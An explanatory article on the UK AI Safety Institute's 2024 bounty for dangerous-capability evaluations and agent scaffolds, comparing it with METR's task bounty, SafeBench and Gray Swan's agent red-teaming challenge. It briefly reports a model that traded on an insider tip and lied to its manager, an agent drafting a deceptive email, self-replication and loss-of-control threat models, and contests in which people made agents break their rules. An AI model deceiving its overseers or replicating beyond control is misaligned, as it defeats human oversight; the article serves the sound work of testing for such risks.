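# Bounties paid by government AI safety institutes for new evaluations

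## Safety institutes, evaluations and agent scaffolds

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies the risks of the most advanced AI models, mainly by testing them. Britain set up the first one in November 2023. A year later, that institute offered bounties to outside researchers and firms who could build new tests of dangerous abilities, or the software that turns a model into an agent. A bounty is a payment promised in advance for work that meets a stated specification. The institute's own staff already made such tests and software, and it wanted more of them.

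### The British institute and its counterparts

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the UK's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and replaced the Frontier AI Taskforce, an earlier government team. The department's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives the institute's mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The department wanted a public body because few private organisations were testing the most advanced models, most testing took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results. It also thought only governments could handle the secret knowledge that some tests require, such as knowledge about weapons.

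UK AISI mainly tests models before deployment. A developer gives the institute access to a model before its public release, and the institute looks for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards and reports its findings while the developer can still act on them. UK AISI is not a regulator. It cannot block a release and does not certify any model as safe. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described its work as a "secondary check" on what developers do.

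Developers take part voluntarily, because no law lets UK AISI compel a company to share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. That mattered in September 2026, when the press reported that the White House had asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days before access returned. British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, though UK AISI had written in September that nobody outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. By October it was testing the newest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

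The bounty dates from the months when the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that it would become the AI Security Institute, keeping the same abbreviation. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name better matched the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

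The American counterpart, part of the standards agency NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. NIST now lists it under a third name, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It too relies on voluntary agreements with developers. The European AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models and, unlike the American body, can legally require them to provide information and access.

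### One evaluation from start to finish

In 2024, UK AISI used the word "evaluation" for sets of questions, experts probing a model by hand (red-teaming), experiments comparing people who have a model's help with people who have only a search engine, and tests of agents. A buyer of evaluations needs a narrower category, repeatable tests that other people can run and get comparable results from. Such a test consists of instructions, data, an environment and a scoring rule.

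The simplest kind of evaluation is a fixed list of questions. The institute's researchers gave models from 2021 to 2023 a set of 101 microbiology questions, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. Because the questions stayed the same, the increase reflects differences between the models.

An agent evaluation tests whether a model can carry out a task, not just answer questions. In an invented, harmless example, a folder holds forty invoices as text files, some paid and some not, and the model is told to add up the unpaid ones and save the total in a file named "answer". The model works in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that contains little besides the folder and has no route to the tester's own systems. The tester can restore the sandbox to exactly the same state before each run. The model lists the files, opens them, works out which invoices are unpaid, perhaps writes a few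 lines of code to do the sum, and saves a number. A short scoring program then compares that number with the correct total, so no person has to judge the result. Because a model does not act identically each time, the tester might run the task ten times and report that the model passed seven.

UK AISI's usual format is similar. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an essay the AI Security Institute published before it was renamed, describes "capture the flag" tasks, in which an agent has to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. The agent either finds the flag or doesn't, so scoring is automatic. But pass-or-fail scoring loses information, because a model that reads all forty invoices and gets the final addition wrong receives the same zero as one that never opened the folder. The institute therefore gives partial points or splits hard tasks into milestones,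 to measure how close a model comes even when it fails. For free-text answers, a second language model can do the marking with an expert-written rubric, and the testers check its marks against human ones.

A dangerous capability evaluation has these same parts, but it tests whether a model can perform a harmful action or has a skill that such an action requires. Testers often cannot safely try the harmful action itself, so they build a stand-in. Specialists in the relevant field must then show that success on the stand-in is evidence of the harmful capability, which good code alone cannot establish.

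### What a scaffold adds

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. If it is given only the invoice instruction, it cannot open the folder. It might reply with sensible advice on bookkeeping, or it might make up a total. Either way, it scores zero on every run, even if it is able to do the work.

An agent scaffold is the software that closes this gap. The AI Security Institute describes it as a set of tools, a prompting procedure and error handling. The tools let the model request an action, such as listing a folder or running a program. The scaffold carries out the request in the sandbox and returns the result as the model's next input. The prompting procedure lists the available tools and may instruct the model to plan first and check its work before it finishes. Error handling lets the model recover from mistakes. If it mistypes a file name, for example, the scaffold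 returns the error message and the model can try again. This loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or runs out of steps. With the scaffold, the same model processes the same forty invoices and writes the right number to the answer file.

A poor scaffold is harder to spot than a missing one, because the test appears to work. If the scaffold cuts off output after twenty lines, the model sees only twenty of forty invoices and fails, even though it correctly adds up the unpaid ones it sees. A scaffold might also end the run at the first error. If a task takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it then completes the task in only about 35% of runs (0.9^10). If the scaffold allows one retry at each step, and the retry is as likely to succeed as the first try, each step works 99% of the time and the whole task about 90%. That assumption is generous, since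 models do repeat their mistakes, but most of the jump from 35% to 90% would still come from a few lines of code around the model, with the model unchanged.

Scaffolding is one method of elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance so that a test does not understate what it can do. Testers also reword prompts, adjust the model's settings, train it further on the kind of task being tested, and bypass its safeguards. Bypassing safeguards is necessary because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that cannot do it. UK AISI therefore asks developers for a "helpful only" version, which lacks the training that makes the public version refuse.

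Safety testers worry about weak elicitation more than a software buyer would because a government using a weak scaffold may conclude that a model cannot do something dangerous, and a user with a better scaffold may later find that it can. UK AISI's staff conceded in the same essay that they had "a long way to go" before claiming to reach what a well-motivated user could get out of a model. They also listed new third-party agent frameworks among the events that could justify retesting an old model. Testers will overrate a model if they tune the scaffold on the tasks they later score, so they usually keep separate sets of tasks for tuning and testing.

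UK AISI kept building its own agents after the bounty. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (2025) reports that the institute's agent held the best result on Cybench, a public set of cyber-security challenges, and ranked third among general-purpose agents on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software. Such rankings compare combinations of model and scaffold, so a strong model can make up for a weak scaffold, or a strong scaffold for a weak model.

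An evaluation also needs software to connect the task, sandbox, scaffold and score. UK AISI wrote a framework for this called Inspect, which its staff use to write their tests, and released it as open source. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators also use it, including in the United States. A shared framework allows a test built in one place to run in another without much rewriting.

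### "Autonomous systems" in 2024

UK AISI sorted its early testing into misuse, societal impacts, safeguards and autonomous systems. Misuse means that a model helps a person who wants to do harm. The autonomous systems category covered AI that acts online with little supervision and whose actions affect the real world. The concern, termed "loss of control" in the founding paper, was that people may lose the ability to oversee or stop such AI. The institute's published examples in 2024 were systems that create copies of themselves online, persuade or deceive people, or build AI models more capable than themselves.

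Self-replication means that a system sets up working copies of itself on computers outside its operators' control. If a system could do this, switching off the original would not stop the copies.

Agents at the time were a long way from that. For the Bletchley summit, UK AISI worked with METR, a research organisation that tests agents, to demonstrate an agent that had been told to obtain a volunteer student's login details through a deceptive email. The agent made a plan, researched the student and drafted the message, but failed to finish setting up an email account to send it from. Apollo Research, another outside group, put a model in charge of a simulated share portfolio and had a "colleague" give it an illegal insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied about it when its manager asked. Dangerous capability evaluations deal with what an agent can do, as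 METR's demonstration did, rather than what it will do under pressure, which was Apollo's subject. UK AISI cautioned that these were demonstrations for a broad audience and not robust research. They are also old, and by the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were themselves disclosing rogue behaviour by their agents.

Testing self-replication as a single task would mostly produce scores of zero, from which a tester would learn very little. UK AISI's 2025 agenda describes breaking the top-level ability into smaller ones and drawing them as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of boxes joined by one-way arrows that never loop back. In the invoice task, the boxes would be finding the files, reading an invoice, telling paid from unpaid, and adding up. The staff then build a test for each box, often with mock websites and networks. Their self-replication benchmark had 50 such tasks. A model may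 pass many of the parts well before it can manage the whole, so these passes give some warning. They can also mislead because, as the ten-step arithmetic shows, a model that handles every part fairly reliably may still fail most of the time when it must do them all in sequence.

### The suite, and why it had to be broad

An evaluation suite is the set of evaluations that an institute keeps and runs on each model it tests, so that results are comparable. UK AISI periodically runs its automated tests on publicly available models, which gives it a baseline for interpreting a new model's score.

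The AI Security Institute found that models' performance varied greatly between areas of cyber-security, so a low score in one area was poor evidence about the others. Its staff therefore wanted tests for every relevant way an ability could lead to harm. By 2025, the cyber suite alone had more than 80 automated evaluations.

Developers with release dates also give testers too little time to invent tests, so UK AISI designs and reviews its evaluations, and even drafts the report of results, before it gets the model. Its staff then aim to test in tiers. They start with light automated tests that cover many areas in a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If a result looks worrying, they spend another one to two weeks on partly manual work. For large jumps in ability, they follow this with several weeks of testing with outside experts and sometimes human volunteers. The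 staff called this their "ideal end state", so it is more an aim than a settled routine.

In a system like that, the automated round determines where to direct more labour-intensive human review, so a danger the suite doesn't test for may go unnoticed. Adding tests does not make any single test more reliable, and UK AISI warned against making strong claims from automated results alone, but careful work elsewhere cannot make up for a missing test. Each new test needs a task, a working environment, a scoring rule and preferably a human score for comparison. In the founding paper, the department already expected the institute to develop evaluations both independently and with outside organisations.

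## How a bounty differs from a prize, a grant and a contract

A government institute that wants outsiders to build tests for it can pay them in several ways. Suppose it wants the invoice test, in which a model adds up the unpaid invoices in a folder. With a bounty, the institute publishes the test's requirements, promises a sum, and pays it to a builder whose finished test meets them. With a prize, it announces a competition for tests of office work and has judges choose the best entries after the deadline. With a grant, it funds a research group that has proposed to study how models handle paperwork. The group may build the invoice test along the way, or find that the idea doesn't work and publish that. With a procurement contract, the institute picks one firm to build the test to order, at an agreed price and by an agreed date.

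Organisers use these words loosely. Some competitions are called "bounties", and governments have offered "prizes" for closely specified work. Four questions distinguish the arrangements more reliably than their names do: who specifies the work, when the parties fix the price, what triggers payment, and who bears the loss if the work fails.

| Instrument | Who specifies the work | When the price is fixed | What triggers payment | Who loses if the work fails |
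|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | The buyer, in an open call | Before the builder does the main work | The buyer accepts the work as meeting the specification | The builder, who has worked unpaid |
| Prize | The organiser sets a theme and criteria; entrants decide what to make | Before entry, but only for the winning places | Judges rank the entry among the best | Every entrant outside the winning places, including those with good work |
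| Grant | The researcher, in a proposal that the funder approves | Before the work, as a budget | The funder approves the proposal | Mostly the funder, though the researcher's reputation may suffer |
| Procurement contract | The buyer, often in talks with the chosen supplier | When both sides sign | The supplier delivers the work or reaches an agreed stage | The supplier under a fixed price; the buyer if it has agreed to cover costs |

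Buyers announce amounts early for both bounties and prizes, but someone building for a bounty knows what an acceptable test will earn, while a prize entrant knows only what the winners will earn. If ten people submit good and different tests, a bounty can pay all ten, but a competition with three awards pays only three. A buyer offering a bounty can still cap its budget or refuse duplicates, provided it says so before people start building.

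The table omits ownership of intellectual property because it varies within each instrument. *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement* (Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot, 2011) lists the terms of 21 prizes. In 14, winners kept their intellectual property but had to license it. In four, they had to hand it over. In the other three, all run by the US military's research agency DARPA, they could keep it without licensing it.

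### The economics of paying for research

Economists draw similar distinctions under different names. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, define a prize as a payment from general revenue to a researcher who delivers a specified invention, which is a bounty by the definition above. The British government's 1714 offer of cash for clocks accurate enough to help ships navigate the oceans was also a bounty, although histories call it a prize. Economists use the term "research tournament" for a competition in which the best entry wins.

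More broadly, funding programmes can be divided into "push" and "pull" programmes. Rietzke and Chen (2016) explain that push programmes, such as research grants, subsidise what goes into research regardless of results, while pull programmes reward what comes out. Bounties and prizes are both pull programmes. A procurement contract can be either, depending on whether the buyer pays for delivery or for costs.

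Gallini and Scotchmer point out that the US National Institutes of Health do not withhold grant funds when a project fails to deliver, because the grant is meant to cover costs as they arise. Researchers still have a reason to deliver, because funders look at what earlier grants produced when they consider the next application. This incentive works for a university laboratory that applies every few years, but less well for a software engineer who has one good idea for a test and may never apply again. Open calls are partly aimed at such people.

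Gallini and Scotchmer credit Wright's *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983) with the first formal treatment of how the choice among these instruments should depend on who knows what. They start with the case where everyone knows what an invention would cost and be worth. The best scheme then is for a public sponsor to choose the most valuable projects and pay for them on delivery, out of taxes. Patents do worse because a patent holder charges more than it costs to supply one more user, so some people who would have benefited go without. The case for patents therefore has to rest on hidden information. If only firms know which inventions are worth making, the prospect of a monopoly leads them to use that knowledge.

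Patents hardly suit an evaluation made for a government's private suite, because it has few customers and the institute itself decides how much the test is worth. Gallini and Scotchmer consider payment on delivery most natural where the sponsor defines the value of the work, as with military equipment. Tests of dangerous capabilities seem similar, though the sponsor can misjudge their value.

Naming a price also partly solves the problem of knowledge scattered among firms. Gallini and Scotchmer describe two firms, each with its own costs and its own hunch about what a product is worth. One could build it cheaply but doubts that anyone needs it, while the other is sure of the need but would have to spend too much. Neither goes ahead, even though anyone with both firms' information would tell the first to start. They show that ordinary prizes, patents and auctions cannot pool this knowledge.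 A published bounty spares the cheaper builder from guessing whether there is a buyer. But if a builder privately knows that the institute has asked for the wrong test, the bounty cannot draw out that knowledge.

Brennan and colleagues also base the choice mainly on how much the buyer knows. They distinguish buyers who know both their needs and the technology, those who know only their needs, and those who know neither. Prizes, by which they mostly mean payments for a stated goal, suit a buyer who can describe the need but not the solution, and who has to share the risk by guaranteeing a return to whoever succeeds. For evaluations, this suggests that an institute with a complete design should hire programmers. If it can name a danger but isn't sure how to turn it into a safe, scoreable task, a bounty makes more sense. If it doesn't yet know which dangers to test for, it probably wants a grant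 programme.

All of this assumes that the buyer can tell whether it got what it asked for. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, assumes instead that a sponsor often cannot observe how hard researchers work and that a court cannot verify how good their results are, so a contract that pays for good research may be unenforceable. Taylor proposes a tournament in which a prize fixed in advance goes to whoever produces the innovation most valuable to the sponsor. Because the sponsor has to pay someone, it saves nothing by claiming that all the work is poor.

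With a bounty, the buyer decides whether a submission is acceptable and keeps its money if it isn't. Gallini and Scotchmer raise this worry about proposed prizes for vaccines, where a sponsor could easily find reasons not to pay. Anyone can check that an evaluation runs, that its scoring program recognises a right answer, and that a person can finish the task from the instructions alone. But experts have to judge whether a high score is evidence of a dangerous ability, and a builder has little recourse if the buyer's experts disagree. Detailed acceptance rules reduce the problem, as does dividing the work into stages so that a builder learns of a rejection early.

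In Taylor's model of tournaments, each researcher puts in less effort as the number of contestants grows, so letting everyone enter isn't optimal. *Performance Responses to Competition Across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments* (Boudreau, Helfat and colleagues, 2013) tested this kind of prediction on 2,796 contestants in 774 software contests that had assigned people at random. Most contestants performed worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled performed better. An institute that wants one outstanding test might therefore accept a crowded contest. If it wants many competent tests to fill the gaps in a suite, a crowded contest is a problem because it discourages contestants of middling skill. A bounty that pays for each acceptable test avoids much of that discouragement.

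With a procurement contract, the buyer can negotiate with firms, find out which are efficient and make its offer only to them. Gallini and Scotchmer regard this as more effective in principle than an offer open to all, but they add that negotiation is costly and sometimes politically impossible. Negotiation also favours suppliers the buyer has heard of, which is a drawback in a field where the right person may be a graduate student.

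Buyers can combine these instruments. Che, Iossa and Rey (2020) find in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* that the best scheme combines a cash prize with a follow-on contract, and relies mainly on the contract. An inventor whose idea proves valuable enough gets an advantage when the buyer chooses who will carry it out. This suits evaluations, because somebody has to repair and update a test after the sale, and its author knows it best. But Maurer and Scotchmer (2003) argue in *Procuring Knowledge* that there is no single best way to support research, and that comparisons make sense only within a particular creative setting.

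### METR's task bounty

The clearest example of a bounty for AI evaluations outside government came from METR, the non-profit that had worked with UK AISI on its agent demonstration for Bletchley. METR's *Bounty* was a public call for difficult tasks on which to test AI agents. It was open before 2024, since staff answering early questions promised quicker replies "from Jan 1st". METR revised the price rule on 5 February 2024, and by 14 March had marked the notice as out of date and referred builders to a newer guide.

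METR paid for work at three stages. Someone who submitted only an idea got a one-in-ten chance of $200, worth $20 on average, if METR developed the idea into a full specification. METR paid $200 for a written specification, which had to describe the task, the computer environment, the steps to a solution, the scoring and the time a person would need. The large payments were for implementations, meaning working code with documentation and evidence of testing.

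For an implementation, METR offered a base price of three times what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. If an engineer paid $100 an hour would need 10 hours, the base price would be $3,000. METR added a percentage bonus for tasks that covered a gap in its collection, were relevant to a threat, were easy to set up or were unlikely to appear in a model's training data. A 50% bonus would raise the price in this example to $4,500. METR told the builder the price when it approved the specification, before the expensive part of the work began.

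This rule meant METR didn't have to estimate what a test was worth, which is the hard part of pricing one. It also encouraged builders to make long tasks, which METR wanted most. At the same hourly rate, a 20-hour task had a base price of $6,000. But the price depended on how long a task took to do, not how long it took to build, so a short task in a complicated environment could pay poorly for the work involved. The builder also supplied the first estimate of the hours and had an incentive to round up.

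METR expected testing to be a substantial share of the labour, and it took a good part of the money. Another person, with no inside knowledge of the solution, had to work through the task from its instructions and record their progress every half hour or so. METR worried that an agent might pass or fail for the wrong reasons, such as a scoring bug, an ambiguous instruction or an accidental shortcut. The author and the tester could split the payment as they liked. On the 10-hour task, one full test run at $100 an hour would take $1,000 of the $3,000, leaving the author enough for 20 hours at the same rate.

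On the four questions, the implementation stage is a bounty. METR specified what a task had to satisfy, set the price before building began and paid for work that met the requirements. A builder whose task failed them was not paid for the time spent. Staged approval limited that loss, because a builder could find out after writing a few pages that a plan was unsuitable. The earlier stages are less clearly bounties, because METR paid for specifications that met its requirements well enough that its staff would "feel excited about them", a standard that depends heavily on taste.

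The terms also put off at least one supplier. A writer of data puzzles offered METR an unreleased one, and METR asked what it would cost to have the puzzle converted to its format and never published where it might end up in training data. The writer refused the second condition because the puzzle was for people to play. METR then suggested sharing it with players by email. A specification written for testing AI models can exclude work that meets every technical need, and the buyer may only learn this if it talks to the people who decline.

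### SafeBench, a prize for published benchmarks

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, ran its SafeBench competition from 25 March 2024 to 25 February 2025. With funding from Schmidt Sciences, it offered $250,000 for benchmarks that measure AI safety, split into three awards of $50,000 and five of $20,000. A benchmark is an evaluation that many groups use to compare models.

The organisers named four areas (robustness, monitoring, alignment and safety applications) and let entrants decide what to build. *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, the Center for AI Safety newsletter issue that announced the winners, reports nearly a hundred entries. A panel judged how clearly each entry assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy its measurements were to evaluate. Entrants could not know in advance whether their benchmark would be good enough,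 because that depended on the other entries. The prize money divided by roughly a hundred entries comes to about $2,500 each. That is less than METR's base price for a single 10-hour task, and a complete benchmark usually contains many tasks.

Teams entered partly because the rules accepted benchmarks they had already published, provided these had come out after the opening date. An academic group that lost still had its paper. The prize probably paid for some work that would have happened without it, which is good for the entrants but less good for a sponsor that wants new tests.

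The three top awards went to Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level cyber-security challenges; AgentDojo, which has 97 realistic tasks for agents that handle untrusted data; and BackdoorLLM, which covers hidden behaviours planted in models. The five smaller awards went to CVE-Bench, JailBreakV, Poser, the Situational Awareness Dataset and BioLP-bench. Their subjects range from weaknesses in web applications (CVE-Bench) to models' knowledge of themselves (the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has more than 13,000 questions).

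SafeBench required entrants to publish their code and data by default. For benchmarks dealing with dangerous capabilities, the organisers would decide case by case. The papers, code and data of all eight winners were public, including those of BioLP-bench, which tests whether models can find and correct mistakes in biology laboratory protocols.

Governments could use the results without buying anything. The British and American institutes had both run Cybench on models before the prize announcement. Students and professors at Stanford created the test, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. An institute that is content with public tests may therefore not need a bounty, but it gives up control over what people build and when, and it cannot keep the test private.

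Unlike METR's bounty, the one described in *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) was a small prize competition. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, called for reproducible examples of agents pursuing goals their users had not intended. Entrants submitted a prompt and a packaged environment in which the organisers could run it, so the entries had some of the parts of an evaluation. The organisers chose the nine they found most compelling from 295 submissions and paid $1,000, $500 or $250 for each, $3,750 in all. One of the criteria was "viral potential". An entry could meet every stated criterion and still earn nothing because others were more striking.

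### The Agent Red-Teaming Challenge

UK AISI took part in a much larger competition a few months after announcing its own bounty. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* on its website from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants earned money from a $171,800 prize pool when they made anonymous AI agents break their rules. Gray Swan (2025) named UK AISI as the main sponsor and judging partner, with further money from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers.

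By the table's criteria, the challenge was mostly a prize, with a few bounty-like payments attached. About $96,000, or 56% of the money, went by rank: $86,000 to the people with the most breaks and $10,000 to those who found the most cases of agents refusing harmless requests. Another $45,000 came from pools that the organisers divided equally among valid breaks. Those payments rewarded anyone who met the standard, as a bounty does, but nobody could know the price per break beforehand. In the rules' example, 3,000 breaks sharing $15,000 would earn $5 each. Only the remaining $30,800 had a fixed price and a stated condition. It paid $300 to the first person to break a given model on every target in a weekly round, and $100 to each of the first 50 newcomers to succeed. Later participants who did the same thing got nothing from this money.

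Automated judges gave an immediate verdict on each attempt, and participants could appeal to a person. UK AISI helped calibrate the automated judges and handled the appeals, while its American counterpart served as a co-judge. Neither the company running the contest nor the developers whose models were under attack made the final decision. Independent judging would also partly address the concern that buyers will reject good work to save money, but it takes expert staff time, and the challenge drew 1.8 million attempts.

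Whether any of this bought evaluations depends on how strictly one defines "evaluation". UK AISI counted red-teaming as a form of evaluation in 2024, and the challenge produced success rates for 22 models. But the participants supplied only inputs, which are one part of a repeatable test. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which staff of Gray Swan and UK AISI wrote with others, reports that the organisers created the 44 scenarios, including the simulated tools and the criteria for success. The organisers then selected 4,700 entries to build a benchmark that they planned to keep as a private leaderboard.

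The sponsors bought raw material from which the developers among them could make evaluations. Gray Swan gave those developers the full set of entries for this purpose, and in that sense the money did lead to new tests. Participants achieved about 62,000 breaks, so the purse came to less than $3 per break, and only 161 people received any cash. The general terms of Gray Swan's site give the company and its partners an irrevocable licence to use and share every submission, whether or not it wins. METR's offer was very different, because it paid people for finished tasks that METR had accepted.

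The competition format has continued. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a later Gray Swan contest with the British and American institutes as partners. The contest ran in the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, then in April, June, July and August. Repeating such contests makes sense because developers fix weaknesses and release new models, so old entries become less effective.

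### Which governments have run a bounty

Strictly defined, a government bounty for evaluations must also have a public body as the buyer, and that body must be buying tests or the software needed to run them. METR's programme doesn't qualify because METR is not a public body. The red-teaming challenge had a government sponsor, but it collected inputs and paid mostly by rank. The European Commission's later tender for evaluations is a procurement contract.

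In the United States, the public record points to competitions. CAISI describes red-teaming contests on its research blog as "a unique way to assess" how secure AI systems are, and it has helped judge them. A bounty would go further, because the institute would promise to pay outside builders for tests that meet its own specification.

That leaves the bounty UK AISI announced in November 2024, the only government programme found so far that fits. It is unclear whether the institutes in Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Canada, France or Australia have made a similar offer, and a small call for submissions in one of those countries could easily attract little notice abroad.

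## The UK bounty of November 2024, from proposal to payment

UK AISI opened its bounty on 5 November 2024 with a web page titled *Bounty programme for novel evaluations and agent scaffolding*. Wang, Arbeid and seven other members of staff invited individuals and organisations to build tests of what AI agents can do on their own, and to sell or license agent scaffolds to the institute. They thanked METR, which had run its own task bounty, for its guidance. Builders had a little over four months to go from a first idea to a finished product.

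### Two stages

UK AISI held two one-hour sessions, on 6 and 11 November, where people could ask about what it wanted. Staff planned to cover their testing methods, the risks they were focusing on, and Inspect, the institute's testing software. The first session came a day after the launch, too soon for most people to have a design to ask about, but UK AISI later posted recordings of both.

In Stage 1, applicants submitted a design for an evaluation or a proposal for a scaffold, and didn't have to write any code. For a test like the invoice task, a design might describe the contents of the folder, the instruction to the model, the scoring method and the reason the result would matter. A member of UK AISI's technical staff then reviewed each submission, so even weak proposals took up expert time.

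Successful applicants went on to Stage 2, where they agreed a timeline with the institute and built what they had proposed. Those building evaluations also received £2,000 for computing costs, mainly for running their tests on AI models. This was in effect a small grant before any bounty, since builders qualified by reaching Stage 2 and would have received the money even if their test later failed. The page listed no such award for people building scaffolds, although they too would have had to run models to show that their software worked.

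*Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, describes how builders submitted finished tests to UK AISI. The builder worked in a private copy of UK AISI's template and ran automatic checks until the code passed them. The builder then invited a UK AISI reviewer into the copy and opened a pull request, a standard way to propose new code for review before it is accepted. Once the reviewer approved the test, UK AISI moved it into its own private collection and took over its maintenance. All seven people who wrote the standard had also put their names to the bounty announcement.

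UK AISI promised full payment only for evaluations that met its criteria. It set a final submission deadline of 15 March 2025 but hoped to receive most of the work by 15 February.

### The revised offer

UK AISI changed the terms while the call was open. The two surviving versions of the page differ on several points that mattered to builders.

| Term | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
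| Stage 1 deadline | 30 November 2024 | 14 December 2024 |
| Decisions on Stage 1 | 30 November to 5 January | 15 December to 19 January, or sooner for early applicants |
| Last day for finished work | 15 March 2025 | 15 March 2025 |
| Payment for an evaluation | At UK AISI's discretion | £100 to £200 per development hour, as an indication |
| Feedback while building | No promise | Repeated feedback |
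| Scaffolds | A general request with one example | The same, plus a list of existing scaffolds to convert to Inspect |
| Finding a partner | No offer | Introductions to applicants with similar ideas, on request |

The most important change was to payment. The first version was barely a bounty, because it named no price in advance. Wang and colleagues wrote that the amount would depend largely on the development time required and on how well the work met the judging criteria. A builder reading this in early November knew what would count in a test's favour but couldn't tell whether a good test would earn £500 or £50,000.

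In the revised version, UK AISI expected to pay £100 to £200 per development hour, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task. This was much closer to a bounty but still not quite a fixed price, because the top of the range was five times the bottom and UK AISI promised more for exceptionally good and laborious work. It also said it would try to tell Stage 2 builders early what their chances were of "winning the bounty payout", a phrase better suited to a competition. Builders might have got a firmer figure when agreeing the timeline with staff, but UK AISI did not promise one on the page.

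UK AISI attributed the later deadline to "higher-than-expected interest" but gave no figures for actual or expected interest. High interest is not an obvious reason to extend a deadline, though the explanation makes more sense if people were asking for extra time or hearing about the programme late. After the change, one line on the page still gave the deadline as 30 November.

The extra two weeks for designs reduced the time for building, because the final date did not change. Someone who heard on the last possible day would have had 69 days to finish under the first timetable, but only 55 under the revised one, or 27 to meet the February date that UK AISI preferred. Finishing a 75-hour test by the February date would take about 19 hours a week, which is a lot for someone with a full-time job.

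UK AISI also explained on the revised page how the bounty differed from its Systemic AI Safety grants, which were open at the same time. Those were seed grants of up to £200,000 for UK-based research organisations, sometimes with foreign partners, to study the risks of AI across society. A lone programmer with no institution could apply only for the bounty.

### What one evaluation could earn

Suppose an evaluation takes 60 hours to develop. The builder would earn £6,000 at £100 an hour, or £12,000 at £200 an hour. With the £2,000 for computing, UK AISI would spend £8,000 or £14,000 in total.

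The institute's own range suggests how much work it expected. The lower rate gives 30 hours for £3,000, and the higher rate gives 75 hours for £15,000. Most of the tests would therefore have taken one person between a few days and two weeks of full-time work.

The risk of rejection made these rates less generous than they look. A builder who thought they had a 60% chance of passing the final review could expect £3,600 to £7,200 on average from the 60-hour test, or £60 to £120 an hour. If the Stage 1 design had taken another ten hours that UK AISI didn't count as development, the average would drop to about £51 to £103 an hour. A security consultant with paying clients might well turn that down, but a graduate student who wanted to work in the field might accept it, especially as a good submission would introduce them to the people who hire there.

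UK AISI based the payment on both time and quality, which probably means that the hours set the base and the quality set the rate. If so, payments for two tests that each took 60 hours could differ by £6,000. The phrase "development time required" is also ambiguous. It could mean the hours a competent builder would need, in which case a fast programmer would earn more per hour worked than a slow one, or the hours that builders reported, in which case slow work would earn more in total. The announcement doesn't clarify this, and UK AISI referred applicants to a separate document for further details of the payout.

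### Paying for building time or for difficulty

METR had priced its tasks by difficulty, starting from three times the cost of paying a person to do them. The two methods can give very different prices for the same test.

In one hypothetical test, an agent has to find one file somewhere in a mock company network. An expert would need two hours to find it, but the network would take 60 hours to build. UK AISI would pay the builder £6,000 to £12,000, while METR's method gives a base price of £600 if the expert's time costs £100 an hour. In another test, the agent has to train a small AI model to a certain accuracy. This might take a person 40 hours, while the builder would need only 20 hours to write the instructions and the scoring program. UK AISI would pay £2,000 to £4,000, and METR's base price would be £12,000.

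Paying for building time makes it worthwhile to build tests with complicated environments, even if the tasks are short. This suited UK AISI, which was trying to fill gaps in its suite, some of which probably existed because the missing tests were tedious to build. METR's method favours long tasks instead. Neither base price reflects how much the buyer learns from the result, but UK AISI could correct for this through its judging criteria, and METR through its bonuses.

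Builders can take advantage of either method. A builder paid by the hour can overstate their hours, or do real work that adds nothing. For the invoice test, they could spend a week on a realistic accounting website with login pages, when a folder of text files would have tested the same skill. A builder paid by difficulty can pad the task. Using four hundred invoices instead of forty would keep a person busy for nearly ten times as long and take hardly any longer to prepare, but the buyer would learn little more about the model.

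An expert buyer can probably catch padded hours more easily than exaggerated difficulty. UK AISI's staff wrote evaluations themselves, so they could look at the finished code and estimate how long it should have taken. To check a claim about difficulty, someone has to do the task, as METR's testers did.

### The £2.3 million evaluation fund

The government probably paid the bounty through a contract it awarded two weeks before the launch. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for contract notices, lists a £2.3 million contract between UK AISI's parent department and Smarter Society that ran from 21 October 2024 to 31 March 2025. The contract's title appears in Stotles' *AISI Evaluation Sourcing Fund Administration*, a commercial listing with the same description and value. The official notice is dated 9 October 2025, six months after the contract ended, so prospective applicants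 could not have learned the size of the fund from it.

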